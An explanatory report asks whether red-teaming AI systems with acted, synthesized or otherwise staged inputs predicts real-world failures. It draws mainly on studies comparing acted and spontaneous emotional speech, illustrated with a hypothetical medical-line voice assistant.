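# Does Red-Teaming with Acted or Synthesized Inputs Predict Real-World Failures?

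## What are staged and natural inputs, and what should a test predict?

Developers usually test an AI system before release, and much of that testing uses staged inputs, which people or machines produce for a test or study. Testers write hostile prompts, hire actors, synthesize speech, or have one language model play a customer talking to another. Natural inputs are those that people produce for their own purposes, such as a question typed into a chatbot at work or a phone call to a clinic. Staged inputs are easier to get and control, but it is much less clear how far the results carry over to natural ones.

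Suppose a voice assistant answers a medical advice line. Before launch, the developer pays an actor to phone in and panic. She gasps, raises her voice and talks fast, and the assistant passes her to a nurse every time. A month later, a man rings because his wife has collapsed. He is terrified, but he speaks quietly and in fragments, over a bad line, and apologises for bothering anyone. The assistant offers him an appointment on Thursday instead of passing him to a nurse. The actor may have been convincing, but she tested the assistant on only one kind of panic.

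That case is invented, but a published experiment comes close to it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four commercial voice systems play a 911 dispatcher who calls back after a dropped call. The caller cried while insisting that everything was fine, and all four systems closed the call in all five runs. A synthesizer produced the crying voice, and a language model wrote the caller's lines after the first one. Five human listeners all heard distress in the opening clip, so the cue was audible. The experiment doesn't show whether the same systems would hang up on a real crying caller, or how often such calls occur.

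Emergency services have begun to use AI call takers in narrow roles. One system in Lake County has handled more than 35,000 calls, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate reports of car crashes when no human call taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026).

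### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a system fail. It began in the military and spread to cybersecurity and then AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that a broad exercise in critical thinking has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as organised testing to find weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes that definition in describing the company's practice.

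Red teamers mostly aim at coverage. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on red-teaming by the public, describes the main objective as seeing the whole "harm surface" of a system, roughly all the ways it could do harm. A team can do good work by finding forty ways to break a model and still not know how often any of them will come up. The team chose its inputs because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so the share that break the model depends on the team's skill as well as the model's weakness.

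### Kinds of staging

Researchers who study emotional speech have argued about their own recordings for decades, and they have more exact terms for staging than AI testers do. The table lists kinds of speech roughly from most to least staged.

| Kind | Who speaks | Emotion | Who chooses the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized speech | A machine, usually from text | None felt; the tester picks a style | The tester or a language model |
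| Read speech | A person with a script | Usually none | The tester |
| Acted speech | An actor or volunteer | A portrayal on request | The tester, or the speaker when improvising |
| Induced speech | A volunteer | A real one, if the experimenter's method works | Either |
| Wizard-of-Oz recording | A volunteer who believes a machine is answering | Whatever the exchange provokes | The speaker |
| Spontaneous speech | Anyone talking without a script | Whatever the speaker feels; nobody requested one | The speaker |

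In a Wizard-of-Oz recording, a hidden person controls what looks like an automatic system. Batliner, Fischer and colleagues (2003), in *How to find trouble in communication*, used this method to record people losing patience with an appointment-scheduling system. The system followed a fixed script of errors, whatever the user said. For example, it answered a sensible proposal by saying that an appointment at four in the morning was not possible. One speaker responded patiently the first time, but called the system a "snore-bag" when it repeated the line later. Because the system's line was the same both times, the researchers could attribute the change in his reply to his mood. They also recorded an actor who imagined the system malfunctioning and 19 people who read sentences aloud, so the project has acted, read and Wizard-of-Oz speech for the same task.

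The volunteers' irritation was real, but they had no real appointment to make. Batliner and colleagues concede that people without a real need are less involved and more cooperative, and perhaps harder to make really angry. Wizard-of-Oz recordings are therefore staged inputs. Spontaneous speech can also be staged. An unscripted chat in a laboratory is spontaneous, since nobody asked for an emotion, but it is staged because the speakers are only there for the study. A recording of a real emergency call is both spontaneous and natural.

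### Staging has several parts

Staging varies on several scales, although the table shows it as one. *The automatic recognition of emotions in speech* (Batliner, Schuller and colleagues, 2011) separates acting from prompting. Speakers act when they behave as if they were in a situation, and they are prompted when an experimenter names the emotion to produce. The appointment volunteers acted a little and were not prompted. *The Mirror to Our Soul?* (Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger, 2017) focuses instead on how far the voice reflects an emotion that the speaker has. It treats this as a matter of degree, because everyday speech often mixes felt and feigned emotion. It also lists features that tend to accompany acting but aren't part of it: stronger emotion, no real conversation, wording that the speaker reads out, and cleaner sound.

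Inputs can differ in who speaks, whether the speaker feels the emotion, who chose the words, how the item got into the set, and how it was recorded. Two inputs can also differ in only one of these ways. If an actor repeats a frightened caller's sentence over a phone line, the words and sound quality match the original, but the actor doesn't feel the fear. The better comparisons of acted and spontaneous speech try to isolate one difference in this way.

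Many comparisons of acted and natural inputs don't isolate the effect of acting. In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021) trained and tested the same design of emotion recognizer (a model that assigns an emotion label to a recording) on two collections. One held dialogues that ten professional actors improvised in English, and the other held real calls from 485 people to a French medical emergency service. With four emotion classes each, recall averaged over the classes was 63% for the actors and 45.6% for the callers. Acting explains some part of this gap, but we can't tell how much because the collections also differed in other ways. Besides being in a different language, the callers' segments were much shorter (1.7 seconds on average against 4.4) and were recorded by phone at half the sampling rate. The emotion classes differed too, with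 sadness and happiness in the actors' set and fear and a broad "positive" class in the callers' set. The paper calls the improvised dialogues "spontaneous", but they are acted speech in which the speakers chose their own words.

Selection is the easiest part to overlook. Batliner and colleagues cite a case in which recognition of four emotional states rose from 59.2% to 77.5% when the researchers kept only the more prototypical examples. In the French emergency calls, annotators heard almost 80% of the callers' segments as neutral, and Deschamps-Berger and colleagues then dropped 322 callers who sounded neutral throughout. That is sensible for training a recognizer, but the remaining set no longer shows how rare emotion is in the calls.

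The same thing happens with text. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI test set called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real users' prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Each prompt is a natural input, but the set as a whole is very different from ordinary traffic.

Staged inputs are still useful. *Good vibrations*, a review of research on positive emotions in the voice, points out that acted speech gives researchers more control and more accurate acoustic measurements, while spontaneous speech is closer to real life. For example, a tester can ask an actor to say the same sentence in a calm and a frightened voice, which real callers would rarely do.

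### Measuring a voice

Researchers compare staged and natural voices mainly by measuring fundamental frequency, intensity and speech rate. Fundamental frequency, or F0, is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, and listeners hear it as pitch. At an F0 of 200 hertz, the folds open and close 200 times a second. The variability of F0, given as a range or standard deviation, matters as much as its average, because a narrow range sounds monotonous. Intensity is the energy of the sound, measured in decibels, and corresponds roughly to loudness. Speech rate is the number of words or syllables per unit of time, with pauses counted in the time. F0, intensity and timing make up most of prosody, the part of spoken language that a transcript leaves out.

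Formants are the resonances of the vocal tract. They shift as the tongue, jaw and lips move, so they differ between vowels and between clear and mumbled speech. Voice quality includes traits such as roughness and breathiness. Two common measures of it are jitter, the small variations in timing from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer, the equivalent variation in loudness. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* describes a voice with high jitter as sounding shaky.

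The tester of the medical line does not yet have an agreed acoustic description of real fear to compare with the actor's panic. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech* (Schewski, Magimai Doss and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 studies, leaving out any with actors or simulated emotions. It found that anger goes with higher F0, louder speech and a faster rate, but found no consistent pattern for fear and anxiety. About three in ten of the studies were of low quality, so a pattern may still be found.

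### External and predictive validity

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the original study. Predictive validity is narrower and refers to how well a test score predicts a later outcome, here failures in use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) classes it as a kind of criterion validity, which is the degree to which a score correlates with an outside standard, and uses performance in deployment as that standard. Measuring predictive validity requires both test scores and later outcomes for several systems or several types of failure.

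A test result can differ from what happens with real callers and still help predict their failures. Suppose acted tests always find a third of the failures that real callers encounter. Anyone who knows about this bias can multiply the result by three. The 911 experiment's main finding may well hold for real callers, but Bartelds and colleagues report that across its three scenarios, the systems' decisions agreed in 119 of the 120 runs without extra instructions, so the test cannot predict which system will do worse.

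A benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out part of what it should cover, which is why *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls reliability necessary but insufficient. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed use isolated single-turn exchanges, with one message and one reply, whereas real conversations continue. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said that their own safety evaluations rely on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. Five is a small sample, but people who build benchmarks would have good reason to use published ones if they trusted them.

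### Four things a test may predict

Asking whether a test "predicts real failures" runs together four questions, and a test can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Is the failure possible? One clear failure is enough to show that it is, provided a real user could produce an input like the one in the test. A clean run is much weaker evidence, since the testers may have missed the input that matters.
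2. Which of two models, or two conditions, is worse? Here both face the same inputs, and a bias that affects both equally drops out.
3. Will the failure become more or less common in use? This depends on the new model and also on what people bring to it.
4. How often will it occur? For this a tester needs to know how the model handles each kind of input and how common each kind is.

Williams and colleagues judge their own forecasts in a similar way. They check whether the list of failures was complete, whether each known failure rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the actual ones. They call the last check the most ambitious, because a good estimate of the rate also shows whether the failure became more or less common.

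An example with invented numbers shows how the answers differ. A developer has two versions of the medical-line assistant, A and B, and plays each one 1,000 recordings of actors pretending to panic. An assistant fails if it ends a call that a nurse should take. On the real line, 500 of every 100,000 callers are panicking. Their panic is quieter than the actors', so both assistants miss it more often. For simplicity, assume that neither assistant makes this mistake with other callers.

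| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 acted calls | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
| Failure rate with panicking real callers | 60% | 30% |
| Failures in 100,000 real calls | 300 (0.3%) | 150 (0.15%) |

The acted test shows that the failure can happen, and it ranks the assistants correctly. As an estimate of how often a call will go wrong it is hopeless: 30% against a true 0.3% for A, a hundred times too high. The developer might correct for how rare panic is, using

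failures per call = share of callers who panic × failure rate with those callers.

Using the actors' figure for A gives 0.5% × 30% = 0.15%, half the true rate. For B it gives 0.05%, a third of the true rate. The first error came from prevalence, the share of real calls that have the property in question. This second error came from the acting, and knowing the prevalence doesn't remove it.

The answer to the third question can be wrong even when the answer to the second is right. Say the developer replaces A with B, and in the same month the local hospital starts sending its overflow calls to the line. The number of panicking callers rises from 500 to 1,200 in every 100,000. B still fails with 30% of them, which makes 360 failures, up from 300 with A.

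## What changes when actors re-enact spontaneous speech?

The gap between the improvising actors and the French emergency callers was hard to interpret because the two collections differed in many ways. Re-enactment removes much of that problem. Researchers transcribe a recording of spontaneous speech, describe the situation to an actor, and record the actor saying the same words. Both recordings then have the same language, wording, situation and emotion label.

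Keeping the words the same matters a lot when measuring pitch, because pitch varies with the sentence as well as with the speaker's mood. Questions and statements have different pitch patterns, and pitch also changes between the beginning and end of a sentence. Someone who compares a spontaneous, frightened question with an acted statement may therefore measure a difference in grammar instead of the effect of acting. When the actor repeats the original sentence, the researcher can subtract the original's pitch from the re-enactment's, which removes whatever the sentence contributed to both.

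Ideally, comparing spontaneous speech with its re-enactment would isolate the effect of portraying an emotion instead of feeling it. In practice, the speaker and microphone also differ, and the actor usually reads from a page.

### The Hindenburg broadcast

On 6 May 1937, the radio reporter Herbert Morrison was recording a routine description of the airship Hindenburg landing in New Jersey when it burst into flames in front of him. He wept, hyperventilated and briefly lost his voice. Williams and Stevens (1972) compared a recording from a real event with an actor's simulation of it. In *Authentic and play-acted vocal emotion expressions reveal acoustic differences*, Jürgens, Hammerschmidt and Fischer (2011) identify the event as Morrison's report and say that, to their knowledge, this was the first direct acoustic comparison of real and acted emotional speech. The emotion affected F0 and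 its variability more strongly in the actor's voice than in Morrison's.

Few people would doubt that Morrison's distress was real, which is a great strength of the comparison, but it involves only one reporter and one actor. In the same paper, Williams and Stevens recorded "method" actors reading a scenario and found that the acoustic signs of an emotion sometimes differed between speakers. The reporter and the actor may therefore have differed for reasons unrelated to acting.

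The old recording also plays too fast, by at least 3% according to the audio historian Michael Biel, because the discs ran too slowly during recording. This makes Morrison's voice sound higher than it was. If Williams and Stevens used an uncorrected copy, the speed error would have made the gap between him and the actor look smaller than it was, so it can't explain the result.

### Re-enacted radio interviews

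Jürgens and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with far more speakers. They searched a German radio archive for interviews in which people spoke with anger, fear, sadness or joy. Some people were interviewed during the event, such as those facing a current threat, and others were looking back, such as parents talking about the death of a child. The researchers left out talk shows, where guests are more likely to perform.

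They cut 80 fragments by 78 speakers from these interviews, with an average length of just under two seconds. They wanted fragments whose words didn't reveal the speaker's emotion, and had 64 people read the transcripts to check. For example, a frightened speaker said "Up to the window crossbar", and a sad one said "I have known him for 43 years."

Then 42 performers re-enacted the interviews: 31 professional actors, ten drama students and a singer. Each received a longer stretch of transcript, a description of the situation and the name of the emotion. They never heard the originals, so they couldn't copy the intonation. They also didn't know which two seconds the researchers would use, so they couldn't concentrate the emotion on that phrase. They repeated the passage as often as they liked and picked their favourite take. The researchers recorded 30 of the re-enactments outdoors because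 35 of the original fragments came from outdoor recordings, and listeners might otherwise have recognised the actors by the quieter background.

The interviews are natural inputs because nobody gave them for a study, but we know less about the speakers' feelings than about Morrison's. Someone retelling an old loss may not feel it as they did at the time, and people may perform a little for a radio microphone, as Jürgens and colleagues accept. A member of the research group labeled the emotions from context, filing talk of a loss under sadness and a verbal attack under anger, and nobody measured what the speakers felt. The study therefore compares people talking about things that mattered to them with people asked to sound that way.

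### Differences in the sound

The researchers cut 997 vowels, averaging about 0.08 seconds each, out of the clips and took many measurements of each one. Many of these measurements were correlated, so the researchers used principal component analysis to combine them into 13 independent factors. Five of these factors differed between the originals and the re-enactments.

The actors' vowels had more energy at low frequencies, a less clear tone, a broader first formant and more shimmer. Harmonics are the multiples of F0 that make up a voiced sound, and the actors' lower harmonics were also stronger compared with their higher ones. This was the only difference that appeared reliably in both "a" and "e". The researchers found no reliable difference overall for "i", which had fewer usable vowels. They suggest that the actors spoke in a slightly breathier voice, although they didn't find the extra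 noise that breathy speech should contain.

Over the whole clip, the actors' pitch varied more. The standard deviation of F0 was about 8 Hz higher in a re-enactment than in the original with the same words. Speech rate didn't differ, whether or not pauses were included.

The radio station and the researchers used different recording equipment, which may account for some of the vowel differences. A microphone can change the balance between high and low frequencies but has almost no effect on pitch (F0), so the pitch result is more trustworthy than the vowel results.

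### Did the actors just sound more aroused?

Jürgens and colleagues had expected the actors to sound more aroused. Arousal here means the bodily activation that comes with states such as rage. Its effects on the voice are fairly well known, so the researchers could check the idea one measure at a time.

| Measure | Expected if actors sound more aroused | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Average F0 | Higher | No difference |
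| Speech rate | Faster | No difference |
| F0 variability | Greater | Greater |
| Frequency with the most energy | Higher | Lower |
| Width of the first formant | Narrower | Broader |

Only F0 variability differed in the expected direction, which is good evidence against the idea that acted emotion is just a more intense version of spontaneous emotion. But aroused people also speak louder, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the actors did, because they had no control over how the radio interviews were recorded.

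The researchers also tested whether acting changes some emotions differently from others, such as anger and sadness, and found no such interaction between source and emotion. If there is none, a tester could apply the same correction to every acted emotion. But the vowels didn't differ reliably between the four emotions, so measuring them was unlikely to reveal an interaction. Jürgens and colleagues say that they can't rule one out. They suspect that the vowels were too short and that the speakers' emotion was spread thinly over long passages. They couldn't test F0 variability for an interaction because each emotion had its own sentences.

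### How listeners responded

In *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures* (2013), Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues played the clips to 120 people, 40 each in Germany, Romania and Indonesia. None of the Romanians or Indonesians spoke German. For each clip, listeners chose one of the four emotions and said whether the speaker was authentic or acting.

Listeners were poor at telling the re-enactments from the originals. On average they were right 58.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They got 67.8% of the originals right but only 49.6% of the re-enactments, mostly because they tended to answer "authentic" whatever they heard, which raised their score on the originals and lowered it on the re-enactments. German listeners did slightly better than the others, at 62.4%.

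Acting still affected which emotion listeners heard. In all three countries, they recognised anger more often when it was acted and sadness more often when it was authentic. The paper's estimates imply that the odds of a correct answer were nearly four times as high for acted anger as for authentic anger, and about 1.8 times as high for authentic sadness as for acted sadness.

Listeners in all three countries leaned towards answering "anger" for acted clips, whatever the emotion. When the researchers separated this leaning from the ability to tell the emotions apart, they found few differences between acted and authentic speech. Acting may therefore have made the clips sound angrier without making anger easier to distinguish from other emotions. A test that included only acted anger would not reveal this, since every extra "anger" answer would count as correct.

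Acting made no reliable difference to how well listeners recognized fear and joy. We can infer little from this about the panicking callers on the medical line, because listeners were close to guessing on fear in both versions. Two seconds from the middle of an interview may be too short for listeners to detect fear. A whole phone call gives them much more to go on, including the words, which the researchers had deliberately made uninformative in the clips.

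### Do better actors help?

In *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice*, Jürgens, Grass and colleagues (2015) tested whether better actors would solve the problem. They gave the radio transcripts to 39 people without professional training, including students and teachers, then played the originals and both sets of re-enactments to 128 German speakers. Each listener heard 60 clips and never heard the same sentence twice.

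| | Radio speakers | Professional actors | Non-actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips that listeners judged to be acted | 27.3% | 57.5% | 49.1% |
| Emotion recognised correctly | 46% | 45% | 43% |
| F0 variability (standard deviation) | 23 Hz | 31 Hz | 33 Hz |

Listeners recognised acting more often in the professionals than in the non-actors. After correcting for listeners' tendency to answer "authentic", the researchers found that listeners did no better than chance at recognising the non-actors' anger, fear and joy as acted. Yet the non-actors' pitch varied as much as the professionals', and more than the radio speakers'. Listeners can't have relied on pitch alone, or they would have recognised acting equally often in both groups.

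The professionals differed most in their vowels, perhaps because of speech training. Both groups of performers used the same model of microphone, so the microphone is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The non-actors' vowels didn't perfectly match the radio speakers' either. On two measures of how energy was spread across frequencies, the radio speakers fell between the professionals and the non-actors.

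In this study, the vowels did differ between emotions, with anger standing out for its higher F0, but the researchers still found no sign that acting changed one emotion more than another. That makes the earlier lack of an interaction between acting and emotion easier to believe, at least for vowels.

The difference in pitch may have arisen because the speakers were reading, since neither the professionals nor the non-actors had to learn their lines. Jürgens and colleagues leave this open. Recording people who read the same transcripts without trying to express anything would help separate the effects of reading from those of acting.

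Krahmer and Swerts (2008), in *On the Role of Acting Skills for the Collection of Simulated Emotional Speech*, also expected experienced actors to be more realistic, and also found that they were not. Their main evidence comes from faces, because the judges watched silent video. They used the Velten technique, in which people read increasingly cheerful or gloomy sentences and try to feel what they are reading. After 13 minutes, the cheerful group reported feeling better than the gloomy group. Other volunteers had to act joyful while reading the gloomy sentences or depressed while reading the cheerful ones. Some of them had no acting experience, while 20 were experienced actors or final-year drama students.

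Forty judges rated the last sentence from each speaker on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Speakers who had read neutral sentences scored 3.56.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Induced emotion | 4.69 | 3.29 |
| Acted by novices | 4.70 | 2.89 |
| Acted by experienced actors | 5.71 | 2.40 |

The novices' acted cheerfulness looked about as strong as induced cheerfulness, while the experienced actors' looked a full point stronger. In the negative condition, both groups' acted emotion looked stronger than the induced emotion, and the difference was larger for the experienced actors.

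The judges rated how positive the speakers looked, not how real they seemed. Reading sentences may also produce only a mild mood, so weak induction may explain some of the gap. Krahmer and Swerts mention a follow-up in which Czech participants, who knew no Dutch, judged some of the recordings. Acted emotion also seemed stronger than induced emotion in audio, but the difference was smaller than in video.

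Experienced actors who had played joy reported feeling somewhat better afterwards than those who had played gloom, whereas the novices' reported moods hardly differed. The experienced actors may have felt more of the emotion than the novices and still looked less like the people who weren't acting. So a developer can't assume that an actor who feels the emotion will produce realistic test inputs.

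Acting training may also make some emotions easier to recognise and others harder. Jürgens and colleagues cite an experiment by Spackman and colleagues in which listeners recognised anger and fear better from eight drama students than from untrained speakers, but recognised happiness and sadness worse.

### The same speaker, feeling and acting

The radio studies compare different people, and the best way to avoid this is to record the same person twice. *How we are not equally competent for discriminating acted from spontaneous expressive speech* (Audibert, Aubergé and Rilliard, 2008) uses a French collection called E-Wiz, which does record the same person twice. It consists of Wizard-of-Oz recordings of 17 people who thought they were trying out language-learning software. The experimenters manipulated how well the volunteers seemed to be doing, to produce positive and then negative emotions.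 The volunteers could speak to the software only in one-syllable colour words and the command "page suivante" (next page).

Seven of the volunteers were actors. Immediately after the session, they used the same commands to perform the emotions they said they had just felt. The experimenters asked them to express each emotion the way they had felt it. Both versions are staged inputs, but comparing them separates felt from acted emotion better than comparing the radio pairs does.

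Audibert and colleagues asked 33 French listeners to pick the spontaneous version in each of 24 pairs from four of these actors. With sound alone, 79% of the listeners got more than half of the pairs right. Individual scores across the sound and video conditions ranged from 32.7% to 80.6%, and listeners who did well with one actor tended to do well with the others. If a developer asks a single colleague whether a recording sounds real, the accuracy of the answer could therefore depend heavily on which colleague they ask.

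The better listeners probably relied partly on intensity. In an earlier experiment with E-Wiz recordings, Laukka, Audibert and Aubergé found that listeners rated the acted versions as more intense. Audibert and colleagues compared those ratings with their own results for sound alone, and found listeners did better on pairs with a larger difference in intensity (a correlation of 0.745). But intensity doesn't fully explain the results. In one pair of irritated commands, the two versions were about equally intense, yet 62.1% of answers were correct. In another, the acted version was 16.6% more intense, but only 40.9% were correct.

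Audibert and colleagues later ran a pilot acoustic study of four of the E-Wiz actors, summarised by Jürgens and colleagues. The acted versions had higher and more variable pitch (F0) than the spontaneous ones. Although four speakers are very few, this supports the pitch result from the radio clips, because the same speakers produced both versions and the commands were too short to leave much room for a reading style.

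The higher average F0 is harder to reconcile with the radio study, which found no such difference. Jürgens and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to how researchers usually collect speech. Emotions induced in a laboratory tend to be mild, and actors given only one word or sentence tend to exaggerate. Their own radio speakers had stronger reasons to be emotional, and their actors had long passages to perform. If they are right, some of the apparent effects of acting in other studies are due to differences in emotional intensity.

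### Why "it sounds real" is a weak check

The radio studies suggest that acted speech can sound real and still be a poor substitute for spontaneous speech. Listeners took about half of the acted clips for authentic speech, but acting still changed which emotions they heard across the set. The developer of the medical line would therefore need more evidence than a few colleagues agreeing that the actor sounds like a real caller.

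Warning listeners about acting may not help either. In *Recognizing the authenticity of emotional expressions*, Drolet, Schubotz and Fischer (2014) reanalysed two brain-imaging experiments that used the radio clips and the professional re-enactments. In one, 18 women judged the emotion in each clip. Two thirds of the clips came with an on-screen label marking the speaker as authentic or acting, and half of these labels were false. The labels had no effect on how well the women recognised the emotions, so any effect acting has on listeners' answers probably doesn't depend on whether they believe the speaker is acting.

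Pitch is the most likely cause. In the other experiment, the clips that 24 women called acted had more variable F0 than those they called authentic, and the clips they called sad had less variable F0 than the rest. That would fit the pattern in the three-country study, since pitch typically varies more in angry speech than in sad speech. Across the two experiments, clips with more variable F0 also produced more activity in the left primary auditory cortex, whether the women were judging emotion or authenticity.

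This evidence is only correlational, because Drolet and colleagues sorted existing clips by pitch variability without altering them. Flattening the pitch of an acted clip and playing it again would be a more direct test. The cue is also far from decisive, since the researchers found 15 acted and 15 authentic clips for each of the high- and low-variability groups.

For the medical line, it would be more useful to ask the colleagues what the caller is feeling and compare their answers for real and acted versions of the same words. If they hear fear in the real caller and anger in the actor, the acted recording is a poor test of how the assistant handles fear, however convincing the actor is. The assistant's responses to the two versions also need comparing, because software may react to features of a voice that people ignore.

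## Do the differences remain when emotional intensity is matched?

The re-enacted radio interviews kept the words the same, but the emotion could still be stronger in one version than in the other. Researchers usually ask actors for strong emotion, whereas field recordings mostly catch weak emotion, because people rarely feel very strongly in front of a microphone and often hold back when they do. A comparison of acted and spontaneous speech may therefore really be a comparison of strong and weak emotion.

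The developer of the medical line would want to know whether intensity explains the whole difference. If it does, the developer can ask the actor to tone down the performance and use the new recordings; otherwise, the new recordings will still differ from real calls in some other way.

Juslin and colleagues, who used a large collection of recordings to test whether intensity explains the differences, point out that mild and strong versions of one emotion sometimes sound less alike than two different emotions of the same strength. They also suspected that intensity affects how easily listeners can name an emotion. In the psychologist Robert Plutchik's model, emotions become less alike as they grow stronger, so mild anger and mild sadness are more similar than rage and grief. If he is right, spontaneous speech may seem vague only because researchers have mostly recorded mild examples.

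### A collection of 1,877 clips

Juslin and colleagues found 45 collections of emotional speech and obtained recordings from 23. They took 1,877 clips from these, each a single sentence in English, French, German, Dutch or Swedish. The acted clips came from both professionals and amateurs. The spontaneous clips came from sources such as televised debates, clinical interviews and a laboratory task in which people tried to build an impossible Lego model. The speech from the Lego task is, strictly speaking, induced, but Juslin and colleagues kept each collection's original labels, so their "spontaneous" clips include some induced ones.

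Three speech researchers and three students rated the emotional intensity of every clip from 0 (none) to 4 (much). The acted clips averaged 1.58 and the spontaneous clips 1.28, so intensity was a modest confound in this collection. The difference would probably have been larger if both sets had been picked at random, but Juslin and colleagues did that only for the acted clips and searched the spontaneous recordings for the most emotional passages. The acted clips also sounded slightly more negative, had cleaner sound and contained fewer words that revealed the emotion.

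Both kinds of clip ranged from no audible emotion to nearly the top of the scale, which made it possible to match them.

### Do matched clips sound equally genuine?

For their first study, Juslin and colleagues sorted the clips into low, medium and high intensity and randomly chose 20 acted and 20 spontaneous clips from each level. No sentence could appear twice, since a repeated line would suggest an actor. The high-intensity acted clips contained only 17 different sentences, so the final set had 117 clips instead of 120. Thirty-two students were told to ignore the words and the strength of the emotion and to rate how genuine it sounded, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely).

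The difference remained after matching, although the researchers had predicted it would disappear. Spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 for genuineness and acted clips 2.66. The gap appeared at all three intensity levels, although it was somewhat smaller for intense clips. It also remained when the researchers left out the clips in Swedish, the listeners' own language.

Listeners also rated intense clips as slightly more genuine (3.27) than medium (2.96) or mild ones (2.99), which counts against the idea that acting sounds false because actors overdo it. Juslin and colleagues speculate that listeners think strong emotion is hard to fake. If so, an actor who tones down the panic might sound less genuine.

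The matching was imperfect. Among the intense clips, the spontaneous ones contained more revealing words than the acted ones (1.52 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 4) and had poorer sound (2.50 against 3.31). Neither feature correlated with the genuineness ratings across the 117 clips, so they probably don't explain the gap.

The choice of clips is a bigger worry. The main statistical test compared each listener's average ratings, so there is good reason to expect the same result from other listeners, but less reason to expect it from other clips. Juslin and colleagues also couldn't match the sets of clips by emotion in this study, so the acted set may have contained more of the emotions that are hard to act.

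### Which acoustic differences survive matching?

The second study matched the emotion as well as its intensity. It compared 217 acted and 211 spontaneous clips of anger, fear, happiness and sadness. Software measured 88 features of each clip, and Juslin and colleagues narrowed these to 13 acoustic cues to avoid picking out chance differences among dozens of features.

Like the radio studies, this study tested for an interaction between source and emotion. If actors raise their pitch by the same amount for every emotion (a main effect of source), anyone who learned from actors to tell emotions apart can correct for the shift by subtracting a constant. Juslin and colleagues don't treat such a shift as strong evidence, because two groups of spontaneous speakers can differ in the same way.

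If actors raise their pitch above that of natural speech for happiness but not for sadness, subtracting a constant from the acted pitch won't remove the difference. Only this kind of interaction, where the difference between acted and natural speech depends on the emotion, shows that actors use a different pattern of cues to express the same emotion.

| Intensity | Higher in acted speech overall | Higher in spontaneous speech overall | Difference depends on the emotion |
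|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Average F0; loudness range; strength of the lowest harmonic compared with high ones; length of voiced stretches | None | F0 range; loudness range; speech rate; length of voiced stretches; length of pauses |
| Medium | Average F0; average first formant; length of pauses | Slope of falling pitch; jitter | Slope of rising pitch; jitter; loudness range |

Eight of the 26 tests for an interaction were positive, when chance alone would produce one or two. For example, in mildly emotional acted speech, the average pitch (F0) range was 1.13 standard deviations wider for happiness than for sadness, but in spontaneous speech the gap was only 0.03. Someone who had learned from actors that happy voices have a wider pitch range than sad ones would find that rule almost useless for the spontaneous speech.

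Fear matters most for the medical line, but the evidence on it is thin, with only 11 clips of mild spontaneous fear. These clips had a narrower loudness range, slower speech and longer pauses than any other group of mild clips, acted or spontaneous. That is closer to the caller who spoke in fragments than to the actor who gasped and raised her voice. But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only the loudness range differed reliably from acted fear.

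The interactions also changed with intensity. Only loudness range had an interaction at both levels, and it involved a different emotion at each. Among mild clips, the range was wider in acted fear than in spontaneous fear. Among medium clips, it was wider in spontaneous sadness than in acted sadness. A correction that works for mild speech may therefore fail for more intense speech.

These results partly conflict with the radio study, in which Jürgens and colleagues found more variable pitch in acted speech but no higher average and no interaction. Juslin and colleagues found a higher average F0 in acted speech at both intensities, but no overall difference in F0 range. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured pitch variability. Juslin and colleagues' F0 range leaves out the highest and lowest fifths of the values, whereas the radio study used the standard deviation,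 which a few extreme values can increase a lot. An actor whose pitch occasionally leaps would stand out more in the radio study. The designs also have opposite weaknesses, since the radio study matched the words but not the intensity, and Juslin and colleagues matched the intensity but not the words.

At each level of intensity, most of the 13 cues showed no interaction, and Juslin and colleagues conclude that acted speech is similar but not identical to spontaneous speech. They may have underestimated the difference, because observers labeled the emotions in several of the spontaneous collections. Real anger that sounds nothing like the usual idea of anger would be missing or mislabeled.

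The study also couldn't compare how acted and spontaneous speech sound when the emotion is intense, because Juslin and colleagues wanted at least ten clips for each combination of emotion, source and intensity, and they had too few intense ones. The study therefore provides some evidence about how acted and spontaneous irritation differ, but not about rage or terror.

### Can listeners name strong spontaneous emotions?

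Some researchers argue that a voice conveys only how aroused or pleased the speaker is, and that distinct emotions such as anger and fear appear only in actors' performances. If they are right, it would be hard to replace actors with natural recordings, because the recordings would contain few distinct emotions to label.

In their third study, Juslin and colleagues played the 60 spontaneous clips from the first study to 17 people, who chose from eight emotions or answered "other". Nobody knew for certain what many of the speakers had felt, so the researchers measured agreement instead of accuracy.

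| Intensity of the clips | Average share of listeners who chose the most popular answer | Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 72% | 0.43 |
| Medium | 58% | 0.33 |
| Low | 46% | 0.17 |

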